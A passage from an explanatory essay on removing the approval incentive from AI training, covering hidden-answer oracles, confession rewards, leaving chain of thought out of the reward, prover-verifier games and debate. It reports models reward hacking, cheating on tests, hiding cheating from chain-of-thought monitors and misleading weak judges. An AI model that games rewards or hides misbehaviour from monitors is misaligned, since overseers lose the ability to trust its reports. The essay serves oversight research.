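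Much of the rest of the design comes from Miller and colleagues' proposal, but the advisers in that proposal are either friendly or hostile. An adviser rewarded for approval would help the player in most positions and do harm where it is easier to persuade people to accept a bad move than a good one. If readers without Stockfish accepted no more bad moves from that adviser than from the copy rewarded for accuracy, we would have much less reason to discount the chess results when judging planners.

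## Attempts to remove the approval incentive

Developers can try to train a planner, like a chess engine, with a reward that doesn't depend on a reader's response. The agreement penalty described earlier leaves approval in the reward and only subtracts something for one known fault. But removing the reader's response from the reward also removes the reward for clarity. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its arguments often left readers unsure. Most attempts to remove the approval incentive involve this trade-off.

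### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a system that can earn reward only when its answer stays hidden. Suppose someone asks an oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions, what a project will cost. Usually the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, a computer hides the answer instead. The project goes ahead anyway, and an automatic system later compares the real cost with the hidden estimate. One suitable reward is

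reward = −I × (F − o)²

Here o is the oracle's estimate, F is the true figure, and I is 1 if the computer hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle isn't told in advance which answers will be hidden, so its expected reward is highest if it always gives its most accurate estimate. The reward for an answer that people read is zero whatever they come to believe, so the oracle has no incentive to mislead them.

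One experiment tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast raised the profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but companies with published forecasts still earned 30% more than predicted, because the network was forecasting what they would earn if nobody read the forecast. That is a drawback for an investor, but it suits someone who wants to know what will go wrong if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that computes its answer as if the answer would be hidden, so that nobody has to hide real ones.

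The automatic system can score only what it can measure. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Nobody can carry out a hidden plan, so the method suits forecasts about plans that someone else has written. The reader also gets a number without reasons, much like a Stockfish evaluation. Developers could also ask for an explanation, but this reward would do nothing to make the explanation clear or true.

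Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as the names of research projects, which leaves it little room to persuade or explain. They suggest funding the recommended project alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle for the difference in performance, which people may judge in an "entirely subjective" way. That would bring approval back into the reward, since the oracle could get a higher reward for a project that impressed the judges than for one that worked. Miller and colleagues suggest using chess advisers to test the first design.

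In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader change, a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Training would reward the system for explaining the observations, whether or not readers liked the explanation. The paper describes this design but doesn't test it, and a theory that predicts well can still be hard to follow. Somebody would also have to turn the probabilities into a plan. If they asked which plan reviewers were most likely to approve, a truthful answer would help them find the most persuasive one.

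### A separate reward for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the main reward unchanged and adds a second output. After the model answers, it receives a prompt to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. A planner trained this way could win approval by leaving out a drawback of its plan, then earn more reward by admitting the omission.

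OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

The reward model that scores confessions has no access to the truth either, so a convincing false confession would earn reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that honesty is still the easiest way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. Once the model has cheated, it can show exactly how, which is easy to verify. If a denial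 would be accepted half the time, confessing earns more reward on average as long as the reward model accepts a true confession more than half the time.

An OpenAI experiment supports this. It used the same weak judge for answers and confessions on tasks that set a word count for each sentence. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at catching its failures. But the model's confessions reported more and more of these failures, eventually nearly all of them.

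A confession has to be clear enough for the judge to check, so this method keeps some of the pressure for clarity. But the main answer can still mislead people. Most missing confessions came from models that misunderstood the instructions or failed to detect a mistake. A planner that had learned to make low estimates as well as report them would therefore have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may honestly report the faults people ask about but omit others.

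### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. If training scores only the answer, it doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could catch o3-mini cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, which worked far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward helped under light training, but under heavier training, models learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning.

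Developers have found it hard to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its reward. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying it had continued not to train on the model's reasoning. But according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error later exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training.

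OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could see the reasoning of some recent OpenAI models, including in about 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear effect on the graders' scores or on how easily a monitor could read the models. The reviewer considered this mostly reassuring but described damage that OpenAI's measurements could miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, that would be about 15 episodes in every million (the review says 150, apparently a slip). Training includes so many episodes that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning it.

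To check for such errors, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning text in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward depends on the reasoning. But passing this check doesn't show that the reasoning is free of training pressure, because training a model's outputs can also change how it reasons. Redwood thinks this spillover could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

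Such a reward also does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their maths model only for correct answers, its working became largely unintelligible.

### Rewarding the reader's success

Developers can also reward an AI for what its reader gets right instead of what the reader likes, which makes the measure from the chess experiments a training target. Miller and colleagues describe how their friendly chess adviser could be trained this way. Another AI would have to be the player at first, because training takes millions of games. People would play later and help the adviser improve. Until then, the adviser might learn to give explanations that suit a program better than a person, as o3's descriptions did.

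A reward for the reader's accuracy doesn't always favour true statements. Suppose reviewers habitually take 20% off any cost estimate. A planner rewarded for the accuracy of the reviewers' final figure would report a £2 million cost as £2.5 million, and they would arrive at the right number. But an accountant who took the plan literally would be misled.

This reward also requires somebody to find out what the right figure was. The prover-verifier game, which is Kirchner and colleagues' training with helpful and sneaky roles, has the same requirement. The smaller model, or verifier, scored each solution, and the team compared the score with the average for other attempts at the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward was:

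| Solution | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average, by v | +v | −v |
| Less convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

(The signs in the top row were reversed for the sneaky role.) Under a pure approval reward, both entries in the top row would be +v. Here the helpful model is penalized more for a wrong answer the more convincing it is, so it has a reason to be clear but gains nothing by convincing the verifier of a falsehood. The method lowered accuracy somewhat, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

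When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for approval, retraining made the verifier harder to fool, but in a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, people judging the solutions became no more accurate. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the model's computing power, training was unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. A verifier as large as the model didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers say poorly chosen training settings may be partly responsible.

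Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that readers accept a claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasive the argument for it is. For example, a wrong answer to a large matrix multiplication passes one quick random test at most half the time, so it would pass five at most about 3% of the time. But if a reader carries out each test correctly 95% of the time and every slip counts as a failure, a correct answer would pass all five only about 77% of the time.

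If reviewers worked this way, a planner trained on their approval would gain little from persuasive writing. Someone reviewing a conference schedule could pick requirements at random and check them against the list of rooms and speakers. For most plans, though, nobody knows how likely a check is to expose a fault. Zhang and colleagues' experiments also used language models in place of people. The answers that passed without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

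### Giving the adviser an opponent

Debate keeps the reward for approval but adds an opponent. Two advisers argue for different answers, and the one who convinces the judge wins. The adviser defending the wrong answer has an incentive to mislead the judge, so the method depends on the other adviser being able to expose the falsehood.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the advisers could read a story but the judges couldn't. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. The table shows how often the judges were right.

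| Study | Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 76% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | People | 70% | 60% |

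Debate did better in every row but the second, where the difference wasn't significant. The AI advisers in that experiment were poor at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy look safer than it did with human advisers. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In the COVID-19 study, judges' accuracy was 63.2% before a debate and 61.4% before a consultancy, so consultancy made them slightly less accurate.

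Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were. They generated up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model predicted the judge would find most convincing. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. The first result makes sense, because a consultant who always convinced the judge would leave the judge right only half the time. The second is encouraging, because it suggests that on these questions selecting for approval helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

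A real planner would normally argue for whatever it judged best, not for an assigned answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as advisers and judges. Advisers arguing alone chose the right answer on 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but judges found them equally convincing when they chose the wrong one. Training on those verdicts would have rewarded wrong answers as much as right ones. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

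Some of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, even if they don't respond to each other. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of argument and three. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate was showing the judge a separate case for each answer. That would be cheaper for a company than debate, since it could ask one planner for the best case against the planner's own plan.

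Debate also helped most when the advisers had information the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a tool confirmed that quotations came from the story. Without that tool, the dishonest debater could have made up a different story. A debate about a plan would need a similar check, such as access to the invoices behind a cost estimate.

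Those experiments used prompts and selection, without training the advisers to win. An experiment summarised in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did train them, using a weaker language model as the judge on maths problems. Answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The paper's own training had better results, as debate kept the judge's performance up, raised the model's peak accuracy and prevented the later decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the critic act more like a checker than an advocate, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. It also cites work in which debate did best of four oversight games, although success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

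Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, which may be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title and says that how to stop debaters from exploiting the judge is an open problem. If people gain more from debates than weak models do, experiments with AI judges may understate how much debate helps human reviewers. But training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so weaker AI judges would probably decide most of the rewards.

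### How selection brings approval back

A developer can remove approval from the training reward and still use it to choose between models. Suppose a company trains five planners with a reward that doesn't depend on readers' approval, and each has an independent 30% chance of understating costs by accident. The chance that at least one does so is then 83%. If customers try all five, prefer low figures and can't check them, and the company picks the customers' favourite, it will probably pick a planner that understates costs. Competition between companies could have the same effect even if each company chose its own model carefully.

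Khan and colleagues' consultants were not trained to persuade, so their results show that selection alone can do harm. Selection can also undermine confessions. Training doesn't penalise admissions, but reviewers may reject plans that come with them. If they do, a developer who keeps the planner with the most accepted plans will favour planners that admit less.

Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible cheating may favour models whose cheating is harder to notice. Developers also train some new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model can pick up habits from one that was trained for human approval, even if its own reward doesn't depend on that approval.

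Stockfish's developers largely avoid the approval incentive because they accept or reject changes by playing games between versions. A company could test planners on old projects whose costs it already knows, and choose between them without using customer ratings. For plans that nobody has carried out, it would have to rely on someone's judgement of how good they look.
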